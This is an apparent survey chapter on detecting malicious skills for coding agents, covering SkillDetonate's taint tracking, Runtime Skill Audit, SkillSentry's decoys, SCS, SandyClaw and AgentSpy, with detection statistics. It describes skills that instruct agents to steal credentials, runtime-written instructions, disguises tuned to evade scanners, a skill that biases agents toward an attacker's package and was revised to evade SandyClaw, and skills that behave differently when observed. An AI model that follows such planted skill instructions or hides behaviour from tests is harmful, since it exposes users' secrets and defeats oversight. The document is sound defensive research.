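Scanners have trouble even with skills that nobody has disguised. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner never blocked a benign skill, but it blocked only 7.4% of the malicious ones. Another rule-based scanner caught 85% of the malicious skills but also blocked half of the benign ones. Scanners that use a language model generally did better. The best result came from skill-vetter, a review procedure that a coding agent follows. With one model, it missed 7.0% of the malicious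 skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the benign ones.

Rule-based scanners miss attacks mostly because no rule matches them. Scanners with a language model more often detect the harmful part and then let it through, which accounted for 64% to 90% of their misses. In about half of its misses, skill-vetter detected a malicious instruction but passed the skill because its folder contained no code to carry the instruction out. This is a serious mistake because ClawHavoc's malware was on outside servers.

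Of the findings behind wrongly blocked skills, 36% concerned access to credentials or local settings, and nearly half of those were normal use of a service, such as logging in. A scanner can detect that a skill reads a key, but it may not determine where the key will go.

A scanner that uses a language model may also give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues ran Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard three times with the same settings on 129 real skills that were hard to classify, its verdict changed for 64% of them.

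In *SkillSentry*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) confirmed that disguises work, though not against every scanner. They tested scanners on skills disguised by Ji and colleagues' two methods. With OpenClaw as its agent, skill-vetter had found 98.7% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench, but it found only 22% of the skills disguised by one method and none of those disguised by the other. Cisco's scanner, in the mode that uses a language model, still found 76% and 98% respectively, but it also flagged about 20% of the harmless skills in each test.

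### Markers in place of secrets

SkillDetonate runs an ordinary coding agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, in a Docker container. A program called a file layer sits between the agent and the disk and handles every file request. It returns files from the skill's own folder unchanged. If the agent or a script requests a file on a list of sensitive files, such as login keys, the layer returns a marker like "#data1" without reading the real file. For any other file, it reports that the file doesn't exist.

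The markers let SkillDetonate observe a skill with the network open at less risk, since a thief would receive only a marker. The skill could still download live malware, so an examiner would be wise to put the container inside a virtual machine.

To follow the marked data, SkillDetonate records system calls from inside the host's kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs when the kernel handles a request. From these records it builds a graph of files and running programs. The rules for following a secret through the graph amount to this:

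read(p, f) and M(f) ⇒ M(p)

write(p, f) and M(p) ⇒ M(f)

send(p, a) and M(p) and a ∉ A ⇒ violation

Here p is a running program, f is a file, a is an outside address, and A is the allowlist of addresses. M(x) means that x is marked as possibly carrying a secret. A program that reads a marked file becomes marked, and so does every file it writes afterwards. If a marked program sends data to an address not on the allowlist, SkillDetonate reports a violation.

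These rules track files and programs rather than their contents, so they still work when a thief compresses or encrypts the data, and the examiner doesn't need to decrypt network traffic. However, SkillDetonate may mark too much. If a program reads a key and then writes an unrelated summary, the rules mark the summary too, although it contains nothing secret. SkillDetonate therefore also tracks individual pieces of text and data inside a program, which helps when one program reads, encodes and sends a secret by itself.

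System calls don't record what passes through the agent's context, but the model has only ever received the marker, "#data1". If that marker appears in a later command, the data must have come from the sensitive file.

### Instructions that appear during the run

A skill can write new instructions for the agent while it runs. Conventional malware analysis can start from a program's files, but a test of a skill that covered only the files present at installation would miss whatever those new instructions led the agent to do.

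SkillDetonate therefore treats every file that the skill creates in its own folder as part of the skill. When the file layer detects a new instruction file there, SkillDetonate gives it to the agent in the same session, as if it had come with the skill. Ji and colleagues call this step closure lift. The closure is the set of files that belong to the skill, including those it creates later. SkillDetonate identifies each file by the operating system's internal record of it, so it still recognises a file that one program creates and another reads.

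### The two policies

SkillDetonate flags a skill if it breaks either of two policies. The confidentiality policy allows data from sensitive files to reach an outside address only if the address is on the allowlist. The integrity policy limits what the agent may change after reading the skill. The skill may cause writes only to approved folders, such as its own, and may not download, install or run a program from an untrusted source.

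The examiner sets the lists of sensitive files, approved folders and approved addresses, and mistakes in these lists can make the verdict wrong. For example, the harmless phone-call skill would break the confidentiality policy if the service that issued its key were missing from the approved addresses. A policy can also be too loose, and one that checked only addresses would have allowed the Claude Cowork leak.

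Some harmful skills break neither policy. Unit 42's financial adviser with the referral links, for example, stole no secret and changed no protected file. Guo and colleagues found that twelve of their 703 real skills target the agent's goals, identity or instructions instead of the computer. One of the twelve also changes a settings file, which the integrity policy might catch, but neither policy has anything to detect in a skill that only biases the agent's answers.

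### One theft, layer by layer

Suppose a skill for writing weekly reports contains a script that steals the user's cloud login keys. The script encodes them and saves the result, and a second program sends it away.

| Step | File layer | System-call record |
|---|---|---|
| The script asks for the key file | Finds the file on the sensitive list and returns "#data1" | Program P reads a sensitive file and becomes marked |
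| The script encodes the data and saves it | Records a new file, F, in the skill's folder | P writes F, which becomes marked |
| Another program sends the data | Passes F through unchanged | Program Q reads F, becomes marked and contacts an unapproved address |

The theft may not be visible in either the agent's messages or the network traffic. Searching the traffic for "#data1" would fail because the encoding has changed that string.

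The graph still links the key file to P, P to F, F to Q, and Q to the outside address. That chain violates the confidentiality policy, so SkillDetonate classifies the skill as malicious. If Q had contacted the same address without reading F, the record would contain a sensitive read and an outside connection but no link between them, and the policy would not apply.

### Detection and false alarms

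Ji and colleagues first tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, an existing collection of artificial attacks, leaving out those that rely on deceiving a person. They used each skill in its original form and in two disguised forms. In the second disguised form, which they call packed, the skill's real instructions appear only during the run. SkillDetonate detected an average of 96.7% of the malicious skills across the three forms. The average drops to 94.8% when it includes a set disguised by another team's method.

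The table compares SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with the same OpenCode agent asked only whether a skill is malicious. The real skills come from MalSkillBench's marketplace collection, not from the generated attacks that had already worked in that benchmark's sandbox.

| Test | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Agent asked for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark skills, original | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
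| Benchmark skills, first disguise | 96.7% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Benchmark skills, packed | 95.3% | 24.0% | 78.7% |
| Benchmark skills, other team's disguise | 89.3% | 84.7% | 38.0% |
| 622 real skills, original | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
| 622 real skills, first disguise | 83.8% | 10.1% | 79.4% |
| 622 real skills, packed | 90.5% | 9.6% | 56.6% |
| Harmless skills wrongly flagged | 2.0% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
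| Time per skill | 153 s | 21 s | 38 s |

SkillDetonate's main advantage is that disguises hardly affect it. On undisguised real skills, Cisco's scanner found more attacks in a seventh of the time. The comparison on disguised skills is also somewhat unfair to Cisco, because Ji and colleagues tuned the first disguise against its scanner. The other team's disguise is a better test of whether SkillDetonate works in general, and SkillDetonate still detected 89.3% of the skills disguised that way.

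The plain agent flagged more of the packed malicious skills than of the originals, but it also flagged 38% of the packed harmless ones, evidently because packing itself looks suspicious. SkillDetonate flagged none of the packed harmless skills, because unpacking a harmless skill breaks neither policy.

Ji and colleagues then removed each of the two main components in turn. Removing taint tracking mainly increased false alarms, from 2% to 16%, because a harmless skill that reads a key and uses the network then looks much like one that steals the key. Detection on the benchmark fell only from 96.7% to 95.8%. Without closure lift, which follows new instructions, detection of packed skills fell from 95.3% to 30.0%, while detection of the other two forms barely changed.

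### What the 87% measures

SkillDetonate detected an average of 87.3% of the real skills across the three forms. Ji and colleagues started with 703 skills and excluded 81 whose harmful effects they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. They argue that this makes the result a lower bound, because the obstacles were practical. But the exclusions could easily have made the figure higher than a user of the present system would see. If all 81 counted as misses, SkillDetonate would have detected about 77% of the 703.

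The 622 cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Yang and colleagues found only 193 distinct skills among the 703, so more than two thirds of the 622 must be copies. Even if all 193 were in the test and SkillDetonate detected 87% of them, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. Some of the skills counted as misses may also be harmless, since Yang and colleagues reclassified some of the 193 as benign.

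Most of these skills do not test the tracking of secrets. Guo and colleagues classified 609 of the 703 as malware delivery, usually through a fake prerequisite like ClawHavoc's. Even if all 81 excluded skills were malware delivery, that type would still make up 85% of the remaining 622. SkillDetonate would normally catch such a skill under the integrity policy, when the agent downloads or runs the untrusted program. The 87% is therefore mainly evidence about that policy, and the evidence for taint tracking comes mostly from the artificial benchmark.

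### How many alarms would be correct

A 2% false-alarm rate sounds low, but on a marketplace where most skills are harmless, it can still produce more false alarms than correct ones. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are correct = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If 1% of skills are malicious, a set of 10,000 contains 100 malicious skills and 9,900 harmless ones. At its measured detection rate of 87.3% and false-positive rate of 2%, SkillDetonate would flag about 87 of the malicious skills and 198 of the harmless ones, so only about 31% of its alarms would be correct.

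The share of malicious skills is uncertain. ESET (2026), a security company, analysed 900,000 skills between March and May 2026 and found over 3,000 malicious ones, about 0.3%. At that rate, about 13% of the alarms would be correct, compared with about 46% at Snyk's higher figure of 1.9%.

The false-alarm rate is even less certain because it comes from 150 harmless cases, which were evidently 50 skills in three forms each. SkillDetonate wrongly flagged three of the 150 cases. If we treat the cases as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. With that range, if 1% of skills are malicious, between 13% and 69% of alarms could be correct.

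The harmless skills in this test also seem to have been easy to recognize as harmless. Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 2% of them in their original form, but Guo and colleagues found that it flagged 9.6% of 4,000 popular ClawHub skills with rules alone and 36.6% with a language model. Popular skills often have good reasons to use credentials, install programs and contact servers, so SkillDetonate might also do worse on them. However, a similar system by Li and colleagues flagged only 2.3% of MalSkillBench's harmless skills and 4.2% of another benchmark's.

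Li and colleagues' system repeats each task without the skill to check whether the agent would have done the same thing anyway. When they removed this comparison, the average false-alarm rate rose from 3.2% to 10%. SkillDetonate runs each skill in a single session without this comparison, so it could flag a skill for the agent's own mistake.

Even so, false alarms would probably be manageable if people reviewed them before a marketplace removed anything. An alarm about a stolen secret includes the specific chain from a file to an address, which a reviewer can check more easily than a model's opinion. Taint tracking also matters here, because with a false-alarm rate of 16% and the same detection rate, only about 5% of the alarms would be correct.

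### Why some attacks never happened

Ji and colleagues examined every real malicious skill that SkillDetonate missed. In most cases, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out, so there was no harmful behaviour to record. Other attacks needed something that the sandbox lacked, such as a working access key, an account or a server that was still online. An attack that depends on a successful login can't continue past that step, because a marker doesn't work as a credential. The few remaining runs exceeded the 900-second limit.

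Ji and colleagues regard the first cause as a limit on coverage, not a flaw in the detector, which reliably records whatever the agent does. The distinction helps somebody trying to improve the system, but a user who installs a skill after a clean test faces the same risk either way. A more cautious agent can also make detection worse, because it may refuse an instruction during the test that a less cautious agent later follows.

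*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a detector that also counts blocked actions as evidence, so the test can reveal even an attack that fails.

The choice of task can greatly affect detection. Li and colleagues normally read a skill's files first and design tasks to trigger anything suspicious in them. When they ran skills without this guidance, they detected only 4% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and 8% in another benchmark, compared with about 95% and 96% for the full system. SkillDetonate does far better without such guidance, perhaps because the attacks it was tested on were easier to trigger, or because it requires less proof than Li and colleagues, who count only completed effects that occur with the skill and not without it. Later systems try to trigger more of a skill's hidden behaviour, and Ji and colleagues suggest more realistic sandboxes and repeated runs with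 different wording.

### Scanners as a first filter

Ji and colleagues would keep scanners as a lightweight first filter and use the test run to decide whether to trust a skill. They also suggest recording a fingerprint of a skill's files when the scanner checks them, then checking that the fingerprint still matches before each use, though this would interfere with skills that update themselves.

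Rule-based scanners are fast. ClawHub's took 0.05 seconds per skill in Yang and colleagues' tests. Scanners that use a language model took between 20 and 271 seconds, depending on the scanner and model, so some were no faster than SkillDetonate, which took 153 seconds, although the machines differed.

If only the skills that a scanner flags get a test run, far fewer runs are needed. With 1% malicious skills and the rates that Yang and colleagues measured for Cisco's scanner with the Qwen3.6 model, fewer than one skill in five would need a run. But a disguised skill that fools the scanner would never reach the sandbox, so the combination would be no harder to evade than the scanner alone.

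Researchers surveying marketplaces have accepted this weakness. According to *Beyond Maliciousness*, the study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 ran only the 4,287 that a first scan had picked out. Its total therefore leaves out any malicious skill the scan missed.

It is safer to reject only known malware with the scanner and test-run everything else. VirusTotal would suit this because it raises very few false alarms. But if 1% of skills are malicious, even a scanner that caught all of them would avoid only 1% of the test runs.

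A marketplace may not need to save more time than that. Guo and colleagues mention that daily submissions to major platforms had passed 500. At 153 seconds each, 500 test runs take about 21 hours, so one machine could just keep up. If 1% of the new skills were malicious, reviewers would get about four correct alarms and ten false ones a day. Testing an existing collection would take much longer. SkillsMP lists more than four million skill files, and one machine would need about 19 years to run them all.

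## Runtime Skill Audit and behaviour that stays hidden in a test

When a test run records nothing harmful, the skill may be harmless, or its harmful part may not have run. Most of the skills that SkillDetonate missed showed no harmful behaviour because the agent never carried out the harmful instruction. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that builds each test around the parts of a skill that look riskiest, so that those parts are more likely to run. Researchers who published later that year paid more attention to what an examiner may conclude when those parts still don't run.

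### Why a quiet run proves little

The agent may refuse a harmful instruction, or finish the task without opening the file that contains it. The sandbox may also lack something the skill needs, such as a mailbox to misuse or an account with an online service.

Other skills cause harm only under certain conditions, such as a particular request, a date or something saved in the agent's memory. Lan and Xiao give the example of a file organiser with a rule that sends certain files away for "review". The rule does nothing in a folder of holiday photos, but it leaks the agent's login file if the folder contains it.

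Code may also behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. Conventional malware has done this for years, and a skill's publisher can have a server respond differently to testers and customers. An examiner can add a missing mailbox, but a skill's author who is working against the test may respond to each improvement in it.

Repeating the run helps with only some of these problems. Suppose the agent follows a harmful instruction with probability q in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs all come out clean is:

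P(n clean runs) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If the harm has a 5% chance of appearing in each run, twenty clean runs in a row happen about 36% of the time, and an examiner needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. If the harm depends on a file that isn't in the sandbox, no number of runs will reveal it.

The examiner can vary the conditions too, but the possible requests, files, dates and server replies are unlimited. For any finite set of test conditions, a skill could behave well under all of them and badly under some other, and its record would look the same as a harmless skill's. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that no test setup is guaranteed to reveal every hidden behaviour. They relate this to undecidability, the mathematical result that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever take a given action. A person can still read a ten-line script and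 see that it is harmless. Skills are harder to check by reading, because a model interprets their instructions and they may load further content from the internet.

### Tests written for one skill

Runtime Skill Audit runs skills on OpenClaw and uses language models for most of its own steps. First, a model reads the skill's files and a static scanner's findings, then writes a security profile. The profile covers the skill's apparent purpose, the tools it probably uses, the sensitive files or data it may touch, and any known attack patterns that might fit. The system doesn't decide at this stage whether the skill is malicious.

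It then writes tasks from the profile. Each task includes a request that an ordinary user might make and the files, mock credentials and saved memories that the sandbox needs for it. For the file organiser, a suitable task would be to tidy a folder that contains a fake login file. A generic request to try out the skill might never trigger the rule about sending files.

OpenClaw carries out the task with only that skill enabled. If the skill needs an application that the sandbox lacks, the system supplies a stand-in, a small program that accepts and records the application's commands. For example, a fake Gmail command records an attempt to forward somebody's mail, although no mailbox exists. Lan and Xiao's stand-ins are deterministic, so a skill that waits for a more realistic reply may still stop early.

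Some runs fail before they reach the part of the skill under test. A model diagnoses the failure, makes a repair from a short list and runs the task again, up to a fixed number of times. It can add a missing file, allow more time, reword the task, make a script executable or allow network access. Without these repairs, an examiner could easily mistake a failed run for a clean one. However, some repairs make changes that might not happen on a user's computer. If a script runs only because a repair made it executable, the test shows what the skill can do with help, which may differ from what it does after an ordinary installation.

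Finally, a model reads the record, which includes messages, tool calls, file and memory changes, and network requests. It gives one of four verdicts and cites supporting events. "Benign executed" means that the agent finished the task without harmful side effects. "Harmful executed" means that the record contains harmful actions, and "harmful blocked" means that the agent recognised something harmful and refused it. "Uncertain" covers incomplete or ambiguous records.

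Lan and Xiao count a "harmful blocked" skill as malicious, which makes sense because the refusal protected only that one run. Their main example is a skill that supposedly tidies reports. The agent read the skill's scripts, noticed that one of them would send the agent's login file to an outside server, and refused to run it, so the record contains no network request. Lan and Xiao present their method as judging what the agent actually does, but the verdict on this skill depends on what the agent found in the code, which a person or a scanner could also have found.

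### Results on 100 skills

Lan and Xiao tested the system on 50 malicious skills, which they built from two existing collections of test attacks, and 50 harmless skills from OpenClaw's public marketplace. They compared it with six static scanners or scanner settings.

| Method | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills wrongly flagged | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguara | 64% | 14% | 75% |
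| Semgrep, general rules | 0% | 2% | 49% |
| Semgrep, rules for skills | 34% | 0% | 67% |
| ClawScan | 2% | 6% | 48% |
| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% | 77% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 98% | 90% | 54% |
| Runtime Skill Audit | 88% | 8% | 90% |

One of these figures must be wrong. If SkillScanner found 35 of the 50 malicious skills and correctly passed 44 of the 50 harmless ones, its accuracy was 79%, not 77%. Runtime Skill Audit would then lead by 11 percentage points instead of the published 13.

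With only 50 skills of each kind, the true rates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 76% to 94% for detection and 3% to 19% for false alarms. The harmless skills may have been fairly easy to judge correctly. Lan and Xiao sorted 31 of the malicious skills under networking, payments or messaging, but none of the harmless ones. The 8% false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence about harmless skills that have a good reason to send email or handle money.

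In a second experiment, the researchers had 20 of the malicious skills rewritten over several rounds to look less suspicious. SkillScanner detected none of them after the first round and Aguara none after the second, while Runtime Skill Audit still detected 19 or 20 in every round. This supports testing skills by running them, since changing how a skill looks doesn't change what it does. But the rewrites were selected for how well they evaded the static scanners, not Runtime Skill Audit. An attacker who designed a skill to hide its harmful behaviour during a test might have evaded Runtime Skill Audit much more often.

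Lan and Xiao measured the contribution of only one part of the system, a store of attack patterns, checklists and lessons from earlier runs. With it, the system found 44 malicious skills instead of 41 and raised four false alarms instead of eight. Chance could explain much of these small differences. The lessons came from an initial set of ten skills, and if those ten were also among the 100, the comparison somewhat favours the store.

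They did not test the system without its tailored tasks, prepared files, stand-ins or repairs, and they published no figures for time or cost. The system probably costs much more to run than a scanner, because each skill needs model calls for the profile, the tasks, the run and the verdict, and sometimes for repairs.

### Decoys and control runs

Li and colleagues give better evidence on some of these points. Their system, SkillSentry, also reads a skill's files to decide what to test, and a separate model call discards any test plan that the files don't support. SkillSentry then runs each task four times. It runs the task with and without the skill in an ordinary simulated environment, and does the same in a copy of that environment with an added decoy, such as a false credential. The decoy is the smallest addition that would let the suspected behaviour happen.

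The comparison amounts to this:

D(w) = E(w, with skill) − E(w, without skill)

E is the set of completed effects in a run, such as a deleted file or a sent message, and w is the environment, with or without the decoy. Subtracting the control run's effects leaves D, the effects that the skill caused. An ordinary test would have missed the effects that appear in D only when the decoy is present. SkillSentry reports a violation only if the skill's files explain the effect and the advertised task doesn't require it, so touching the decoy is not enough on its own.

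One skill in Li and colleagues' tests included a clean-up script that supposedly deleted temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and gave no confirmation. The script deleted files anyway, and did so again when SkillSentry repeated the test. In a control run without the skill, the files survived. An agent that had only read the skill had accepted the claim about confirmation and passed the skill. The control run shows convincingly that the skill caused the deletion, but it can't show whether the skill's author was malicious or forgot to write the check.

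Both the guidance from the files and the decoys seem to improve detection. Without guidance, SkillSentry detected almost nothing. Without decoys, it detected 80% of the malicious skills in one benchmark and 84% in another, compared with about 96% and 95% for the full system. The percentages for the reduced versions are consistent with samples of only 25 malicious and 25 harmless skills per benchmark, so the decoys' effect amounts to a few skills.

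The evidence for checking whether an effect was really completed is weaker still. Li and colleagues report that the average false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 34% without this check, but the published percentages fit a total of just 13 harmless skills, three of which SkillSentry flagged. Requiring a completed effect is sensible, but this experiment can't show how much it helps.

SkillSentry took between 52 and 119 seconds per skill on average, depending on the benchmark. In the slowest case, it used about 188,000 input tokens per skill, roughly 20 times as many as Cisco's scanner with a language model. That may be acceptable for a company checking a few dozen skills, but it would be expensive for a whole marketplace.

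### When the harm can't be reproduced

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, used test runs for a narrower purpose. Their main system, SCS, is a static scanner that translates a skill's written instructions into program-like statements and joins them to the skill's code, so that it can follow data from an instruction into a script. In one example, a presentation skill's instructions require a "backup" of each finished file, and the backup script uploads the file to a stranger's server, though neither the instructions nor the script looks especially suspicious alone.

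SCS picked out 2,473 candidates from 66,157 ClawHub skills, and the researchers then ran each candidate in a disposable sandbox. They supplied false credentials that contained a value unique to that run. If the value appeared in an outgoing request, they knew which run it had come from. A language model could help write the tasks, but fixed rules decided the outcome of each suspicion:

- **Confirmed:** the suspicious step ran, and the record shows the predicted harm.
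- **Refuted:** the suspicious step ran under complete monitoring, and the predicted harm did not follow.
- **Inconclusive:** the agent refused or never reached the step, the run timed out, the monitoring had gaps, or the evidence was too weak.

Under these rules, failure to reproduce the harm never counts as a sign of safety. An examiner can clear a suspicious step only after showing that it ran. A "refuted" verdict covers only one suspected path through the skill, and the skill may contain others.

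The outcomes supported a manual review, which confirmed 627 skills as malicious. Two accounts had published 88% of these, so the number of distinct attacks is probably much smaller. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many suspicions about the other 1,846 candidates they refuted and how many stayed inconclusive, so it is hard to judge how often a test run was conclusive.

The same event can lead to quite different verdicts, as the table shows for the three systems with fixed categories.

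| What happened in the run | Runtime Skill Audit | SCS test run | SkillSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent found a harmful step and refused it | Harmful blocked, counted as malicious | Inconclusive | Unresolved |
| The run failed before the suspicious step | Repair and rerun, otherwise uncertain | Inconclusive | Unresolved |
| The step ran, and no harm followed | Benign executed | Refuted, for that suspicion | No verified violation, if all other required tests also finished |

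How to treat an agent's refusal depends on the purpose of the test. A marketplace trying to keep out dangerous skills has good reason to act on a refusal, at least by sending the skill to a reviewer. A researcher trying to prove what a skill does needs stronger evidence, because an agent can refuse something harmless by mistake.

### Blocked actions and the agent's own account

*The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a way to get evidence of a harmful step without letting it happen. Claude Opus 4.8 runs the skill on dummy data, with instructions to skip anything harmful and record what it skipped and why. However, the examiner never observes what would have come next, such as the contents of a blocked download.

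The agent's notes could also be wrong or misleading. If an agent writes that it refused to send credentials, this doesn't prove that the skill requested them. The system therefore looks for the source of each such statement in the skill's files and compares the statement with separate records of system calls, network traffic and file changes. A security-related statement with no source in the files counts for 45% of its normal score and can contribute at most 25 points out of 100, so it can't reach the threshold of 35 by itself. A dangerous step that the agent blocked counts for 85% if the system can find it in the skill's own files, and receives at least 85 points. Behaviour that the system observed directly counts in full. The researchers set these weights by hand and did not test how other values would change the results.

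Runtime Skill Audit uses a language model to give the final verdict on each skill. It tested which evidence helped by supplying the model with different evidence about the same 140 skills.

| Evidence supplied with the skill's files | Malicious skills found, of 80 | Harmless skills wrongly flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 21 |
| Static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Record of the test run | 63 | 5 |
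| Both | 68 | 5 |

The record of the run helped the model most overall. With it, the model found nine more malicious skills and raised 16 fewer false alarms than with the files alone. With static findings alone, it raised even fewer false alarms but missed most of the malicious skills. Adding static findings to the record of the run helped it find five more malicious skills.

The final model can still override more cautious findings from earlier stages. In one false alarm, a research tool scored 27.5 for its behaviour in the sandbox, below the threshold, and the system's report described its installation command as benign, but the model gave the tool a final score of 92 and classified it as malware. Each skill also ran only once, for at most 300 seconds, so it is unclear how much a second run would have changed the results.

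### A commercial test service

Companies can also buy test runs through SandyClaw, a service that the security company Permiso (2026) launched on 2 April. In July, Alspach (2026) reported in *Okta To Acquire Permiso Security For Identity Threat Detection Expansion* that the identity-management company Okta planned to buy Permiso. Permiso now says on its website that it has joined Okta.

According to Permiso's *Introducing SandyClaw*, a customer uploads a skill, chooses a model and supplies a test prompt. An agent then uses the skill in a sandbox while the service records the model's actions, file access, attempts to read credentials, and network traffic, which it decrypts. Several detection engines look for suspicious patterns in the record. The customer gets a verdict and the full record, and can check whether anyone has already tested the skill.

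Decrypted traffic and a full record are useful because a reviewer can check the verdict against the events. But Permiso's claim that "Nothing the skill does goes unobserved" can apply at most to the run that took place, and the customer's prompt largely determines which parts of the skill are used in that run. A customer who asks a calendar skill to show tomorrow's meetings learns little about what happens when it sends an invitation. Permiso's announcement gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

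Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, tested SandyClaw on an unusual kind of malicious skill. These skills influence a coding agent to recommend a software package that the attacker controls during later, ordinary tasks. The skills steal nothing themselves, and the damage comes only if somebody installs the package, which may happen long after the test. During the test, the agent may do nothing worse than write a program that contains an unfamiliar package name.

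The researchers made the skills with five different models, and SandyClaw at first flagged the skills from all five as malicious. Three static scanners either missed them or rated them low-risk, and only one of four auditing tools based on language models or agents caught them. The result doesn't show how well SandyClaw recognises this attack by behaviour alone, because the service also includes a language model, which Liu and colleagues think may have contributed. They report no harmless skills in the comparison, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

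The researchers then revised one skill in response to SandyClaw's feedback. The verdict fell from "malicious" to "suspicious", and the service now described the run's result as benign. The revised skill still led the agent to the attacker's package in about 66% of coding tasks, down from about 90%. Liu and colleagues treat this as a successful evasion. That seems a little strong, since a careful customer would have somebody look at a suspicious skill before installing it. But the revised skill would have got through to a customer whose agents install whatever the service doesn't call malicious.

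### What a report of "nothing found" should state

When an examiner finds no harm, the report should first identify exactly what they tested. It should include a fingerprint of the skill's files and a copy of anything the skill loaded from outside, because a publisher can change either after the test. It should also name the agent, its model and its software, since the same skill can behave very differently with another agent.

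The reader then needs the conditions of the test: the requests, the number of runs, the date, the prepared files and credentials, the stand-ins, any repairs, and whether the network was open. The most important part is a list of the suspicious steps the examiner knew about, showing which ran, which the agent refused and which it never reached. The examiner should note any gaps in the monitoring, such as encrypted traffic that nobody could read, next to the steps they affect.

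"No violation observed" is a reasonable summary only if every planned test finished and the suspicious steps ran. Otherwise "unresolved" is more accurate, and a marketplace shouldn't display it as a pass. The papers by Lan and Xiao and by Li and colleagues both include a category for inconclusive tests, but their published results report only detections and false alarms. They could also report how many skills were left unresolved.

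An honest summary for an invented calendar skill might read: "In 20 runs on 3 March, we saw no marked data sent to an unapproved address. The script that copies appointments ran in 14 of those runs. The agent refused the import step every time, and we could not test shared calendars because we had no second account." A company that only needs to copy appointments might accept the skill on this evidence, while one that plans to use the import step would know it needs another test.

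## AgentSpy and the checking of recorded system calls

Testers can report which steps of a skill were run only if something recorded them. An agent's transcript leaves out the files a script opens and the servers it contacts. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records these details from outside the agent. The system runs the agent in isolation, logs the system calls of the agent and of every program it starts, and checks those calls against fixed rules.

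### What AgentSpy records

Each run takes place in a micro VM built with Firecracker, open-source virtualisation software. The recording tools run inside the VM and get their events from its kernel. They start once the task is set up and stop before AgentSpy collects the results, so the record covers only the time the agent was working.

In the fullest version of the log, each entry gives the time, the process, the call, the result, and the file, program or server involved. AgentSpy leaves out very frequent calls that don't name a file, program or server, including most operations on files that are already open. The log therefore shows that a program opened a file, but not how much it read. A second tool logs the network traffic, which AgentSpy uses to match IP addresses to server names.

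AgentSpy attributes a system call to the agent through the user account and the chain of processes that led to the call. It doesn't match the call to a step in the agent's transcript, so a reviewer has to compare the two records by hand to find which step caused it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) automates this comparison. Its system also intercepts the model's messages, and links a call to a message if the process descends from the agent, the call follows within a fraction of a second, or the two contain the same file name, address or command. In one test attack, it reduced 521 events to 37, which a second model then assessed. This makes a long record much easier to read, but the final verdict again depends on a model's judgment.

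### From a prohibition to a rule

AgentSpy's security rules fall into four classes. They cover reading credentials, changing or deleting files outside the agent's working folder, running programs from untrusted places or gaining privileges, and contacting servers that are not on an allowlist. Each rule tests a single system call. The prohibition "never read a private key", for example, becomes roughly this:

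alert(c) ⇔ c opens f, f is in a .ssh directory, and f is not a public key

Here c is a system call and f is a file. The .ssh directory is where Linux programs usually keep the keys for logging in to other machines. Since no rule depends on an earlier call, AgentSpy can check every rule in one pass over the record, and the same record always produces the same alerts.

Bühler and colleagues illustrate this with a citation-checking skill. An attacker has added an instruction to refresh a cache with a bundled script before reporting. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server, then runs the citation check the user expects. The transcript shows one command that finished successfully, but the recorded system calls show a program opening a private key and then connecting to an unlisted server. Two rules raise alerts, and each alert identifies the process, so a reviewer can see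 that the same program took both actions.

AgentSpy's rules don't connect the two events, so the reviewer has to. SkillDetonate would establish the link, because it marks secrets and tracks them. If the server had been on the allowlist, AgentSpy would have raised only the first alert, which a harmless skill that logs in to another machine could also trigger. AgentSpy handles tasks that need such access by extending the allowlists.

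Many rules that developers write for agents can't be checked one call at a time. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 statements that require or forbid something. Only 29%, such as "Never push to main directly", could be checked from a single event. Another 16%, such as a requirement to run the tests before committing a change, depended on several events. The rest concerned the contents of files or left no trace in the system. AgentSpy's log contains the times needed to check the order of events, but someone would have to write a different kind of analysis to do so. They would also have to know which command runs "the tests". About 74% of the statements that leave some trace in the system depend on this sort of context.

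### Five attacks in fifty runs

For the security test, Bühler and colleagues used *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with skills containing malicious instructions. They took five of its 202 pairs, one each for data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. In all five, the skill tells the agent to run a harmful script. The agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that had proved easy to attack in earlier tests. It did each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without.

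The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these (78%). AgentSpy raised no alert in the other 32 runs. The paper gives the four classes but no count of individual rules.

AgentSpy caught every completed attack of four kinds and missed every completed backdoor, so "four kinds out of five" describes the result better than 78%. The backdoor added an attacker's address to the project's version-control settings as a place the agent might later send code. That change was inside the permitted folder and the agent never sent anything, so no rule applied. A rule against new addresses would catch the backdoor but also flag tasks that have a good reason to add one.

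The absence of false alarms is encouraging but rests on only 32 runs of five tasks. Even if the runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. In the runs without the instruction, Bühler and colleagues left the harmful script in the skill's folder. AgentSpy correctly found that nothing bad happened in those runs, but that isn't enough to approve the skill, because a marketplace would hardly want one that contains such a script.

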